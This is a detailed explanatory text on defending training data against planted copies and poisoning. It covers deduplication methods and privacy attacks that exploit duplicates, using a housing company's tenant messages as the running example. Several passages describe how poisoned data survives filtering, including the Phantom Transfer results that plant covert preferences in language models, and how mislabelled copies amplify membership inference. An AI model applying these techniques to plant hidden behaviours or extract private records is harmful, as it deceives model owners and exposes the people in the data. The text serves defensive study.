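The 250 poisoned documents all teach the model the same thing, and nothing in the clean text contradicts it. The 600 planted copies repeat 600 different messages, and each copy trains the model a second time on a message it would have learned from anyway. They therefore don't add up to a hidden behaviour, and outnumbering the 250 documents doesn't make them dangerous.

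The finding is more relevant if the advice office's originals contain a marker, because all 600 then train the program to give the same response, and the company may not be able to dilute the effect by adding clean messages. But the figure of 250 comes from language models, and the number could be higher or lower for a small program that sorts messages by topic.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that the success of their attack depended more on the percentage of poisoned data than on the number of poisoned records. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had about the same effect as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. The company therefore can't use one number or percentage for every attack to decide how many suspicious rows are safe to ignore.

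### Poison that survives filtering

*Phantom Transfer* mainly examines whether an owner can remove poison by filtering the data. Draganov and colleagues instructed one language model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to ordinary questions. They removed answers that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it, and trained other models on the rest. The remaining answers looked harmless, such as "59°" in reply to a question about converting a temperature. The models trained on them still tended to name the target when asked for their favourite country, religion or leader.

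None of the 11 defences that Draganov and colleagues applied to the data reliably stopped the attack. They told one language model exactly how the attack worked and had it screen the examples, but it flagged at most 5.8 percent of them. Having another model reword every answer helped somewhat. After training on the pro-Reagan data, GPT-4.1 named Ronald Reagan in 80 percent of its answers when a random tenth of the data had been removed, 64 percent after the informed screening, and 60 percent after the rewording. A classifier trained on samples of the actual poison stopped the attack for Stalin but not for the other three targets.

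In most of these experiments, all the training examples came from the poisoned source. An adversary who adds 600 rows to a file of 50,000 has far less control. Draganov and colleagues did not test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern.

They recommend auditing models after training as well as filtering the data. Questioning the model directly raised suspicion in every test of the standard attack, but also in 30 percent of tests on a clean model. It worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Such an audit would probably find nothing wrong with the housing company's model, which sorts messages by topic as it should.

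Comparing rows exposes exact copies, however innocent the message is, so the results don't mean that planted copies can survive every filter. The examples in *Phantom Transfer* have no such match in the file. A paraphrased copy is harder to catch, because a model that screens each row for suspicious content would find nothing to flag in "The boiler has packed up". But the original is still in the file, so the company has something to compare it with. Rewording all the data weakened the attack in *Phantom Transfer*, but here it could make the copies harder to detect by turning exact copies into paraphrases. The company should therefore remove duplicates before any rewording.

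## Checking a dataset for planted copies before training

The housing company has only 50,600 short messages, so it can compare them in several ways. Developers of large language models have billions of documents, and they usually start with the comparison that needs the least compute, to leave fewer documents for the more demanding ones. Each method finds a different kind of copy, from an unchanged row to a photograph that someone has cropped and recoloured.

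### Hashing normalised records

The check that needs the least compute normalises the text of every row, computes a hash and looks for rows with the same hash. The hash should cover the message but not the row number, because the adversary's copies have new row numbers. One pass through the file finds all 600 unchanged copies but misses any copy in which the adversary changed even one word.

Stronger normalisation finds more copies, but it also merges records that are different. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replace dates, prices and other numbers with placeholders so that web pages built from the same template match. In the charity's file, this would turn "My rent went up to £640" and "My rent went up to £900" into the same message, although two tenants wrote them. Wang and colleagues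 leave computer code unchanged because a different number there can matter.

Identical images can have different filenames, just as identical messages can have different row numbers. Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues (2025), in *LoTUS*, hashed the images in MUFAC, a set of face pictures that researchers use to test unlearning, and found identical images under different names. Some were in both the set to be deleted and the set to be kept, so anyone who tested deletion on that data was partly testing images that were still in the training set. An adversary would plant the same kind of duplicates that MUFAC contained by accident.

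Large pipelines still begin with exact matching. The AI developer Reflection describes a content hash as the first of three stages in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *K2-V2* (2025), a report on another language model, uses a Bloom filter, which is a compact record of what the program has already seen. The filter uses a fixed amount of memory regardless of the number of documents, but it sometimes flags a new document as a duplicate. The company doesn't need a Bloom filter, because it can store 50,600 hashes in a small file.

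Exact matching may miss most of the repetition in ordinary text. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared it with MinHash, which tolerates small edits, on 13,197 prompts that people had typed into chatbots. Exact matching flagged 5.81 percent of the prompts as duplicates, and MinHash flagged 31.32 percent. Some of the extra matches could be prompts that different people happened to word alike.

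### Repeated passages inside longer records

An adversary could put "Dear Sir or Madam" in front of a copied message, which would change the row's hash but leave the message intact. A suffix array can still find the copy. It lists every position in the combined text, sorted by the text that follows, so identical passages end up next to each other. A program then reads down the list and marks any repeated passage above a chosen length. According to *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), this method finds near-verbatim repetition even when the surrounding text differs, but it takes more computation than hashing whole documents.

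Building one suffix array for a very large collection is impractical, so developers split the collection into shards and search each one separately. Wang and colleagues point out that this method doesn't compare copies in different shards. If records are assigned to N shards at random, two copies land in the same shard with probability 1/N. With ten shards, the search would compare only about 60 of the 600 planted pairs.

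The outcome could be worse for those 60 pairs than for the rest. Under the deletion rule that Wang and colleagues analyse, a passage survives only if its shard contains no other copy of it. The program would therefore delete both messages in each of the 60 pairs, including the advice office's originals, and leave 540 planted copies in the file. The housing company can avoid this by searching its small file without splitting it into shards.

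Wang and colleagues split documents at paragraph, line and sentence breaks, hash the pieces, and count how often each piece appears across the whole collection. This finds copies wherever they are stored, but it misses a repeated passage that crosses a break or is only part of a piece.

### MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing

MinHash is the usual method for finding lightly edited text. It treats each record as a set of short overlapping pieces, called shingles, and estimates how much two sets overlap. The measure is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shingles that two records share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

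J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The message "the boiler in my flat has been broken since monday" contains eight three-word sequences. If the adversary changes "monday" to "friday", the two versions share seven sequences out of nine, a similarity of about 0.78. Changing "flat" to "home" instead alters three sequences, because the word is in the middle, and the similarity falls to 5/11, or about 0.45. One word makes this much difference only because the message is short. With five-character shingles, the change from "flat" to "home" gives a similarity of about 0.70.

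The 50,600 messages form about 1.28 billion pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the file's size. MinHash avoids comparing them all by giving each record a short signature. The program runs every shingle in a record through a hash function and keeps the smallest result. The probability that two records have the same smallest result equals their Jaccard similarity, J. The program repeats this with, say, 100 hash functions, and the results make up the record's signature. The share of results on which two signatures agree estimates J.

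Locality-sensitive hashing then cuts each signature into b bands of r numbers, usually called rows. The program flags two records if they agree on every number in at least one band. For a pair with similarity s, a given band agrees with probability s^r, and all b bands fail to agree with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The program therefore flags the pair with probability

P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

With 20 bands of 5 rows, a pair with a similarity of 0.8 matches on any given band with probability 0.8^5, or about 0.33. The chance that it matches on none of the 20 is about 0.0004, so the program flags the pair 99.96 percent of the time. A pair with a similarity of 0.5 matches on a given band only about 3 percent of the time, but the program still flags about 47 percent of such pairs because one matching band is enough.

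Dataset builders often choose stricter settings. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual web dataset, and *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) both use 14 bands of 8. *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025), about a language model for the energy sector, uses 20 bands of 13. The formula gives these probabilities:

| Bands and rows | Similarity 0.5 | Similarity 0.8 | Similarity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bands of 5 | 47% | 99.96% | practically 100% |
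| 14 bands of 8 | 5% | 92% | 99.96% |
| 20 bands of 13 | 0.2% | 68% | 99.7% |

All three settings catch nearly all pairs with a similarity of 0.9, but they differ widely on edited copies. With three-word shingles, a copy of the boiler message that changes "flat" to "home" has about a one in three chance of being flagged under 20 bands of 5, and about a one in forty chance under 14 bands of 8.

Looser settings also flag more pairs that were not planted. Suppose one in 10,000 of the company's pairs, or about 128,000, has a similarity of 0.5 because tenants use the same phrases for the same repairs. With 20 bands of 5, the program would flag about 60,000 of them, a hundred times the number of planted copies. With 14 bands of 8, it would flag about 6,800.

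Many pipelines therefore check the flagged pairs again. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* drops pairs whose signatures suggest a similarity below 0.8, and *Towards EnergyGPT* computes the exact Jaccard similarity for a sample of the pairs. Reflection counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one document into the other. A second check at 0.8 would remove the 60,000 falsely flagged pairs from the list, but it would also miss the edited boiler message. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would catch that copy but flag the 60,000 pairs again.

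False alarms can remove real records as well as take up staff time. If 200 tenants fill in the charity's template letter about mould, their letters will differ only in the rooms, dates and damage, and a loose threshold could leave the company with just one of them. Reflection accepts some false alarms in return for speed and for finding more duplicates, which seems reasonable for a model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The housing company can spare fewer records, especially messages about unusual problems.

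MinHash works at very large scale. *PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) describes a MinHash tool that the AI company Zyphra has used on more than 30 billion documents. But the paraphrases "My boiler is broken" and "The boiler has packed up" share no three-word sequence, so their similarity is zero and no choice of bands will flag them.

### Perceptual hashing of images

Saving a photograph with different compression changes its bytes, so an ordinary hash no longer matches. A perceptual hash is a fingerprint of the image's rough appearance. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) used one to build a collection of 103.8 million images. Their program converts each image to greyscale, shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels, and separates coarse patterns of light and dark from fine detail. It keeps 64 values for the coarse patterns and stores each as a one or a zero, depending on whether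 it is above the median. Two images match if their fingerprints differ in few enough places.

This step, together with a check for repeated web addresses, removed about 19.7 million duplicates within individual sources and another 1.94 million between sources. It tolerates compression, resizing and small overlays, but is unreliable for flipped, cropped or recoloured images because their fingerprints can differ from the original's as much as those of unrelated images.

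Fingerprint matching also produces false alarms. Aubin and colleagues found unrelated pictures, such as a bee, a bird and a coffee mug, whose fingerprints differed in only one place. Each subject was small and on a plain background. By contrast, *ViCo* (2026), which compares training charts with benchmark charts, allows up to four differences and describes false matches at that level as nearly absent. A threshold that suits charts may not suit photographs, so an owner should look at a sample of matched pairs from their own data before deleting anything.

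### Comparing learned features

A trained neural network can turn an image or a text into a list of numbers, called features, so that similar content gets similar lists. A program can then search for each record's nearest neighbours, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction.

Aubin and colleagues used a network trained to recognise copied images. They looked up the 64 nearest neighbours of each image and merged pairs with a similarity of at least 0.75. This removed 5.22 million images that had survived the perceptual hash, including flipped, cropped, recoloured and watermarked copies. The network also gave a similarity of 0.92 to two bar charts that shared a template but contained entirely different data.

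*Institutional Books* (2026) compares perceptual hashing with learned features on 43.7 million pictures cut from digitised books. Hashing alone would have removed 22.2 percent of the pictures, and learned features alone 31.0 percent. One of the largest groups matched by learned features contained 418,436 barcodes, which look similar but mostly belong to different books. The project removed only the 19.6 percent of pictures that both methods identified as duplicates.

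Requiring both methods to flag a pair is sensible for ordinary cleaning because it reduces false alarms, but it works poorly against an adversary, who only has to get past one of them. The housing company should investigate any pair that either method flags, and have someone look at it before deciding whether to delete anything.

Even without an adversary, a careful search misses some copies. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) searched a collection of scanned documents by shortlisting the ten most similar training documents for each test document, then comparing the page images and the recognised text. Everything it flagged was a real duplicate, but it found only 82.9 percent of the duplicates. Larger collections need further shortcuts. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), about an image generator, sorts images into 16,000 clusters by their features and searches only within each cluster. This removed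 about 20 percent of the images, but it misses pairs split between clusters, just as searching each shard separately misses pairs split between shards.

For text, learned features could find paraphrases that MinHash cannot. "The boiler has packed up" should get features close to those of "My boiler is broken", but also close to those of every other message about a broken boiler, including those that aren't copies.

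The charity's original file makes the search much easier. The company can set aside the 50,000 rows that match the original exactly and look up neighbours only for the remaining 600. An employee could read 600 pairs in a day or two and see that each remaining row restates one of the advice office's messages. This doesn't work if the adversary reworded every row, or published the messages in a dataset that doesn't mention the charity.

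### Copies made to get past a filter

Ye and colleagues altered each original image, x_V, to make a copy, x_A. They wanted the difference in pixels, ‖x_A − x_V‖, to be large and the difference in features, ‖E(x_A) − E(x_V)‖, to be small, where E is a network that extracts features. These aims conflict because the more the pixels change, the harder it is to keep the features similar, and a copy whose features differ too much from the original's no longer works as a duplicate.

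Comparing files or pixels is therefore close to useless against such copies, which are made to evade it. Comparing features is more promising, because a copy only works if its features stay close to the original's. Ye and colleagues used a feature-based check in their tests for this reason, but it found only about half of the copies. At that rate, the housing company would find about 300 of the 600 copies and train on the rest.

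A likely reason the check missed half the copies is that it used a different network from the one that guided the copying. Two images can be close in one network's features and further apart in another's. Ye and colleagues don't report how many legitimate images the check flagged, so it is unclear whether a looser threshold would have found the other half without wrongly flagging too many images. They also tested the check on small photographs, and the detection rate for paraphrased messages could be quite different.

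An owner could compare features from several networks and investigate any pair that at least one of them flags, though this would cause more false alarms. The owner could also train a trial model on the data and compare its features. The adversary cannot easily prepare for a model that doesn't exist yet, and a copy whose features in the owner's model are far from the original's probably has little of the original's effect on that model. A marker would be an exception, because it can link two otherwise different images. Ye and colleagues didn't test either idea.

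### When to deduplicate

Ye and colleagues did not test what happens when a model owner removes the copies before training. They used deduplication to screen deletion requests after training, when the model had already learned from the copies. In the main experiments, an owner who recognised the records as duplicates ignored the request, so the model did not change. In later experiments, the owner removed the matching originals too, and the results depended on the unlearning method.

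If the copies were exact, the company would find all 600, drop them and train on 50,000 messages. The later deletion request would then cover only rows that had never influenced the model, so the company would not have to unlearn anything or pay for retraining.

Cleaning would not change the result of the adversary's test, because the advice office's originals are still in the file. But the company could answer the accusation with a record showing that it discarded the rows before training.

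Cleaning also can't repair a model that the company has already trained, and near-duplicates can get past the filter. If the company missed 300 copies, a request to delete them would concern rows that it used in training. In federated learning, the company can't remove the copies before training, because they are model updates that participants send in during training.

Developers differ on where deduplication belongs in a pipeline. *FineWeb2* notes that it typically comes last because it takes so much computation, but its own pipeline runs it before filtering. Deduplicating before filtering is safer against planted copies, because a quality filter might remove an original for its spelling mistakes and keep the adversary's corrected version, which would leave no pair for deduplication to detect.

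The company should repeat the check whenever it adds data. Zyphra's tool compares each new dataset with itself and with everything accepted earlier, without rebuilding its index (the stored signatures it searches). In a test with index entries for a billion documents, this stage took about 1.75 hours. If the company keeps such an index, it can also look up the 600 messages on the day a deletion request arrives.

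### What to do with the copies

Once the company has found the pairs, it can keep one record from each, delete both, or set aside the whole dataset the copies came from.

The standard practice is to keep one document from each group of near-duplicates, as *FineWeb2*, *K2-V2* and *Mix, MinHash, and Match* do. *FineWeb2* also records the size of each group and later uses it to decide which documents to repeat in training. The housing company shouldn't repeat documents from suspicious groups, because that would give the advice office's messages extra weight again.

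Some developers deliberately keep more than one copy. Wang and colleagues delete most copies of long or very common passages but few copies of short or rare ones. Models trained on the resulting data did better overall than models trained on data from the other methods they tried. But an adversary who copies each message only once creates the rarest possible repetition, the kind this rule is least likely to remove.

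If only one record is to stay, it should be the advice office's original, so that a later deletion request for the planted copy can't remove the last one. Common rules for choosing ignore this danger:

- Zyphra's tool keeps whichever record comes first by file and row within a dataset, and it drops records that match an earlier dataset. If the company had processed the adversary's re-upload before the charity's file, the re-upload's rows would stay.
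- Aubin and colleagues keep the image with the highest resolution and the best score for visual appeal. An enlarged copy might beat its original.
- Reflection ranks its sources in advance and removes the document from the lower-ranked one. The housing company could rank the charity's own file above any re-upload, which makes this the best rule of the three for its purposes.

Deleting both records is harder to defend. It removes the advice office's messages because a stranger copied them, and it makes the model worse at whatever those tenants wrote about. The absence of the deleted records can also leak private information about them. Deleting both might make sense for a few messages that look sensitive and add little, but not as a general rule.

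Quarantining the whole source, which means setting it aside, seems best when a clean original exists. The company trains on the charity's file instead of the re-upload and keeps the re-upload in storage as evidence. It loses no data, because the re-upload contained nothing new. The choice is harder with a merged collection that also contains 40,000 useful messages from elsewhere, because the company would have to use its source labels to remove individual rows.

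Yang and colleagues designed their tool to handle such withdrawals. It labels every part of its index with the source dataset, so an operator can remove one dataset's entries without rebuilding the whole index. It also keeps entries for records that it dropped as copies of earlier ones, so messages that appeared in both datasets stay in the index if the earlier dataset is withdrawn. But removing index entries doesn't put dropped messages back into the training file. If the company had dropped the charity's rows in favour of the re-upload's, it would have to process the charity's file again to restore them after withdrawing the re-upload.

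### Telling planted copies from ordinary repetition

A single pair of near-duplicates is very weak evidence of planting. *K2-V2* found that its smallest groups of near-duplicates were typically documents with minor differences in formatting or wording, and a planted pair would look the same. Wang and colleagues found that lines occurring two to four times still made up 21.8 percent of the text in their web data after a first round of deduplication.

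They also read samples of the repeated passages. The most frequent ones were mainly menus, copyright notices, advertisements and other boilerplate. Rarer ones included quotations, reposted paragraphs and text shared between versions of a document. People may independently write the same short phrase, such as "no hot water" in tenants' complaints, but long repeated passages were more likely to come from copying or templates.

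The repeats as a group give better evidence than any one pair. In the housing file, each repeated message appears exactly twice, all the repeats are complete messages, and all 600 come from one advice office. If 600 repeats had fallen at random across the charity's 50,000 messages, only about seven would have come from that office. None of the added rows appear in the charity's original.

This evidence would rule out chance but not an innocent cause, such as a faulty web form at the advice office. An adversary could also copy messages from many offices, vary the number of copies and shuffle the file. The motive matters more if a deletion request follows.

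### What to record

Suppose that the company removes the copies and keeps no log. Two years later, a letter asks it to delete row 50,231, and nobody can say whether the model was trained on that row. For every row that it removes, the company should add to its table of sources:

- the row that it matched;
- the method, its settings and the similarity score;
- the rule that decided which row stayed, and the date.

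The MinHash settings matter because other people may want to repeat the comparison. Anyone with both texts can confirm an exact match in seconds, but a MinHash match depends on the shingle length, the bands and the hash functions. If the company changes any of these, the same two messages might match on one run and not on another. An edited copy also needs a short note from whoever read the pair, because a similarity score alone won't persuade an outsider that one message restates the other.

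The company also needs a list of the rows it did use. Reflection fixes its entire training sequence before training starts, and a separate program checks the result. Every stretch of text can be traced to its source document. The housing company can do something similar by saving a file of 50,000 row identifiers and a hash of that file.

The company should log what it found and leave out guesses about who was responsible. The entry "Row 50,231 matches row 8,114 and is absent from the charity's file" will still be true if a faulty web form caused the duplication.

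## Testing whether copies make private records easier to detect or extract

If the housing company's search misses some of the planted copies, the company trains on certain tenants' messages twice. This can make the messages easier to detect through membership inference. It can also make them easier to extract, meaning that someone who has part of a message can get the rest from the model. The company's model returns only a topic, so nobody can extract a message from it word for word. But if the company also trains a language model on the same file to draft replies to tenants, that model could write out a tenant's message.

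### Why repetition matters

A message with a planted copy changes the model's parameters twice on each pass through the file, but the second change matters more for some messages than for others. Hundreds of tenants write about broken boilers, so the model learns to handle such a message whether or not it appears twice. If a tenant mentions a rare illness and her caseworker's name, details that no other row contains, a copy doubles the model's exposure to them.

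In 2022, researchers measured how much duplicated training text increases memorisation in language models. *FictionalQA* (2025) calls this effect the most widely corroborated result in its field, and early papers explain why developers now take duplicates seriously. Lee and colleagues removed repeated passages from training text and cut verbatim memorisation about tenfold, according to a summary in *Merlin* (2026). In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) had models generate large amounts of text and searched it for passages from the training data. A passage that appeared ten times in the data came out about 1,000 times more often than one that appeared once.

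In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues gave models the beginning of a training passage and checked whether they continued it exactly for 50 tokens. Each doubling of the number of copies added roughly the same amount to the share of passages a model completed. A model ten times larger completed 19 percentage points more of the passages. The sample deliberately over-represented repeated text, so the trends are more informative than the percentages.

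All three papers used unaltered web text. A passage that appears 500 times on the web is often a licence or a menu, which is easy to predict anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from repetition.

### Controlled experiments

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by randomly choosing how often each text appeared. They trained language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They inserted book passages, biographies, chat logs and exam questions into the web text, each 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, after removing web pages that already contained this material. The insertions made up only 0.08 percent of the 100-billion-token collection. The texts inserted zero times served as a comparison group.

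They then tried to use the model's error on each text to distinguish inserted texts from the comparison group. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The score, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen inserted text has a lower error than a randomly chosen comparison text. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

| Times inserted | Passages from little-known books | Biographies | Exam questions |
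|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A text that appeared once was nearly impossible to detect. The adversary in the housing case copies each message once, so each appears twice. Wei and colleagues did not test two appearances, but four raised the score for biographies only from 0.54 to 0.65. To get a large effect in a model like this one, an adversary would need a dozen or more copies of each message, and that many exact copies are easy to find before training.

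This result should not reassure the housing company much, because its file is tiny. Wei and colleagues found that the same insertions left a weaker trace in the larger collection, so how often a text appears relative to everything else is what matters. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a small language model memorised some texts but not others when each appeared once every 10,000 to 100,000 training examples. In the file of 50,600 messages, a message with one planted copy appears about once every 25,300 messages, and it appears again on every pass. If the company trains its reply-drafting model mainly on this file, a single extra copy might matter more than it did in *Hubble*.

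Larger models also memorise more from the same number of copies. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, trained models of three sizes on 83 billion tokens, including 500 book extracts at each of several repetition counts from 1 to 128. They prompted each model with the first 50 tokens of an extract. Below eight repetitions, no model reproduced more than 50 tokens exactly. At 128 repetitions, the 8-billion-parameter model reproduced the next 8,000 tokens perfectly for 248 of the 500 extracts, while the 1-billion-parameter model's longest reproduction was 7,000 tokens, from a single extract. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) likewise found that a 3-billion-parameter model memorises a text only after more than a few repetitions.

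The timing of the copies matters too. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model no longer retained them. Texts inserted only in the last quarter were easier to extract than texts spread evenly over the whole run.

Repetition can also worsen a model's overall performance. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), repeated documents made up a tenth of the training text. In the worst case, the largest model tested did only as well as one trained without repeats using two-thirds of the computing power. The planted copies make up 1.2 percent of the housing file, so the loss there is probably small.

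### Near-copies

An adversary who expects deduplication will alter the copies. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much of the effect of duplication remains after such changes. They trained four existing language models further on text containing made-up 100-token passages and altered versions of each passage. They then worked out how many exact copies would have made the original passage equally easy to detect.

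An altered copy with ten of its 100 tokens replaced counted for 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact one, and a copy with half of its tokens replaced still counted for 0.13 to 0.19. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye replaced four tokens in each copy in an earlier experiment, reported in *Mosaic Memory* (2024). Ten such copies gave an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ten exact copies and 0.59 for a single appearance. These altered copies can escape a filter that looks for 50 identical tokens in a row. MinHash would probably catch them, since two versions that differ in four tokens out of 100 still share most of their three-token sequences.

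Choosing replacement words that kept the meaning of the passage made little difference. Shilov and colleagues conclude that the models mostly retained particular words, and that a paraphrase helps the model memorise the original only to the extent that they share wording. On this evidence, a paraphrase such as "The boiler has packed up" does very little to make "My boiler is broken" easier to detect.

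*Hubble* gives a less reassuring result for facts. Wei and colleagues trained some models on paraphrased biographies instead of exact copies, then asked for details such as a person's university or birthplace. For biographies repeated many times, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases answered more accurately from the name alone than the model trained on exact copies. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which concerns wording rather than facts. A planted paraphrase that repeats a tenant's name and illness could help a stranger extract the illness, even though it leaves her exact words as hard to detect as before.

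### How to score detection

The AUC averages over every possible threshold, so it can hide the risk to an individual tenant. A landlord who wants to know whether a particular tenant complained needs a test whose positive answers are almost always right, even if they are rare. A test can be slightly better than guessing on average without meeting that standard.

Researchers set a low false positive rate, which is the share of records outside the training set that the test wrongly flags as training records. They then report the true positive rate, the share of training records that the test correctly flags, at that setting.

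Suppose a tester has 600 messages from the training file and 10,000 similar messages that the company never used. A strict threshold flags 42 of the training messages, a true positive rate of 7 percent, and 10 of the unused ones, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. About 81 percent of the flagged messages (42 of 52) were therefore in the file. A looser threshold flags 300 of the training messages but also 2,400 of the unused ones, so only 11 percent of the messages it flags were in the file.

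In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) measured the rates in this example on CIFAR-10 with a strong test. The test trains many extra models, called shadow models, half with the record in question and half without it. It then checks which half's confidence on that record is closer to the real model's.

### Copies with wrong labels

*Truth Serum* is mainly about how an adversary can make that test far more accurate by planting copies. The adversary has a record and wants to know whether someone else contributed it to the training data. This question doesn't arise for the advice office's messages, because the charity published them. So suppose the company also trains on 5,000 unpublished messages from a law centre. A landlord has a copy of a tenant's letter about an eviction and wants to know whether she also sent it to the law centre.

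Planting correctly labelled copies of the letter would not help him. The model would then label the letter "eviction" with high confidence whether or not the law centre's original was in the data. Tramèr and colleagues point out that this makes the original harder to detect. Plain duplicate injection therefore makes a message's content easier to detect but hides its source.

Copies with the wrong label work much better. If the landlord's copies are all labelled "parking", the model learns to give the letter that label. A correctly labelled original then pushes the model strongly towards the correct label, so its presence noticeably changes the model's confidence. Before any copies were added, the model's confidence in the correct label for one picture of a ship was almost 100 percent with or without the original in the training set. After 16 mislabelled copies were added, it was between 0.4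 and 28.5 percent with the original and never above 2.4 percent without it.

Tramèr and colleagues tried 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 mislabelled copies for each of 250 images. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the true positive rate rose from 7 to 59 percent on CIFAR-10 with eight copies, and from 22 to 69 percent on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Four copies raised the rate from 0.1 to 43 percent even for the 5 percent of images that had been hardest to detect.

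Exact copies of this kind are easy to catch. The company can hash each message without its label and look for identical messages with different labels. A few conflicts are normal even when labellers are honest, but eight copies of one letter under "parking" should stand out.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning*, targeted a whole class of records instead of a single one. They added 1,000 mislabelled images to 10,000 clean ones, and the AUC for detecting which aeroplane pictures were in the training data rose from 0.69 to 0.93. The mislabelled images force the model to learn the peculiarities of each genuine aeroplane picture, because general features no longer separate the genuine pictures from the mislabelled ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that developers often filter out mislabelled data, so they also built a version with correctly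 labelled pictures of another class. These look normal to a person but have features inside the model like those of an aeroplane.

The paper also covers countermeasures. The version of the attack with correct labels depends on the adversary knowing which ready-made network the owner uses to extract features, so the owner might weaken the attack by retraining that network on other data. Measures against overfitting are another natural choice, since the attack relies on overfitting.

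Later work has extended the threat to secrets the adversary has never seen. In a *Truth Serum* experiment, 64 planted sentences had already cut the median number of guesses needed to find a six-digit number in a language model's training text from 9,018 to 230. Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, assume an adversary who knows only the format of a record, such as a form with a field for an identity number. They got language models to reveal up to 86 percent of the targeted secrets solely by contributing training data. A search for duplicates might find only the repeated form around their planted records, because the records themselves are not copies.

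### What removing duplicates can reveal

Deduplication reduces memorisation, but it can also leak information about the training data. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, studied an adversary who knows that the owner removes duplicates and uses this knowledge to find out what else was in the data.

Suppose the landlord plants one copy of the eviction letter, labelled "parking", and the company deletes every message that appears more than once. If the law centre's file contains the letter, the company deletes both copies. If it doesn't, the landlord's copy stays in the training data. After the model is released, he enters the letter. If the model answers "parking", his copy survived and the law centre probably never had the letter. If the model gives a sensible answer, his copy was deleted, probably because the tenant's letter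 was there too.

This is easier than ordinary detection because the landlord tests for his own record, which he can make as easy to memorize as he likes. Debenedetti and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, and the table gives the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.01 percent.

| What the owner does with duplicates | What the adversary plants | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps them all | Nothing | 2.6% |
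| Keeps them all | Eight mislabelled copies | 6.3% |
| Deletes every copy | One mislabelled copy | 98.0% |
| Keeps one, matching only exact copies | One mislabelled copy | 40.9% |
| Keeps one, matching near-duplicates as well | Eight altered and mislabelled copies | 90.4% |

Keeping one copy is safer than deleting them all, because the adversary's copy sometimes survives even when the original is present, which misleads the adversary. This protection mostly disappears in the last row, where the adversary alters the copies so that each matches the original but none matches another. All eight then survive if the original is absent, but at most one survives if it is present.

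The same researchers describe a text version of the attack, which can reveal one unknown word in a document the adversary otherwise knows, such as the diagnosis on a medical form. Keeping the filter's settings secret gives little protection. The near-duplicate attack still worked when the adversary's guess at the similarity threshold was off by about 2 percent, and the attack with a single exact copy doesn't require a guess.

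The 40.9 percent figure assumes that the company chooses at random which copy to keep. A company that always keeps the copy from its most trusted source, which is otherwise the best rule, would drop the landlord's copy whenever the law centre's letter is present. The signal would then probably be about as clear as if the company deleted both. This matters for the law centre but not for the advice office, whose messages are public anyway.

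The company can avoid the problem by setting aside the whole re-upload and training on the charity's original file. The landlord's row then never enters the training data, whether or not the law centre has the letter, so he learns nothing from its absence. This works as long as the company makes the decision by comparing the re-upload with the charity's public file, without looking at the private messages.

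If the company has to use a public file with strangers' rows in it, it could deduplicate the public and private data separately. The landlord's copy would then stay in the training data in both cases, and he would have to fall back on the method from *Truth Serum*. In Debenedetti and colleagues' tests, that method detected only 4 percent of members with one planted copy. The drawback of separate deduplication is that some messages would remain in the training data twice.

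Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication, because they consider leaving duplicates in place a far greater privacy risk. This seems right for the housing company, since the leak requires an adversary who has planted a copy of a particular letter, whereas memorised duplicates expose tenants to anyone who can query the model.

### A test before release

The company can check whether the repeated messages leak more than the others before anyone outside uses the model. A low error on a message proves nothing by itself, since the model may simply be good at sorting messages about boilers. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, solve this by comparing training records with matched records that the model never saw. Their method is for language models, but the same comparison works for a topic model:

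1. Before training, set aside some messages at random as controls, together with every known copy of them. If the company sets aside row 8,114 but trains on row 50,231, which has the same text, row 8,114 isn't a valid control.
2. Train the model and compute the same score for the controls and the training messages. For the topic model, this could be the probability that it gives the correct label, adjusted for how easy the message is for a model trained on other data.
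3. Choose a false positive rate and set the threshold from the controls' scores alone.
4. Count how many training messages exceed the threshold, separately for those that appeared once and those that appeared twice.

The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. For a record s and N controls, Cooper and colleagues compute

p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1).

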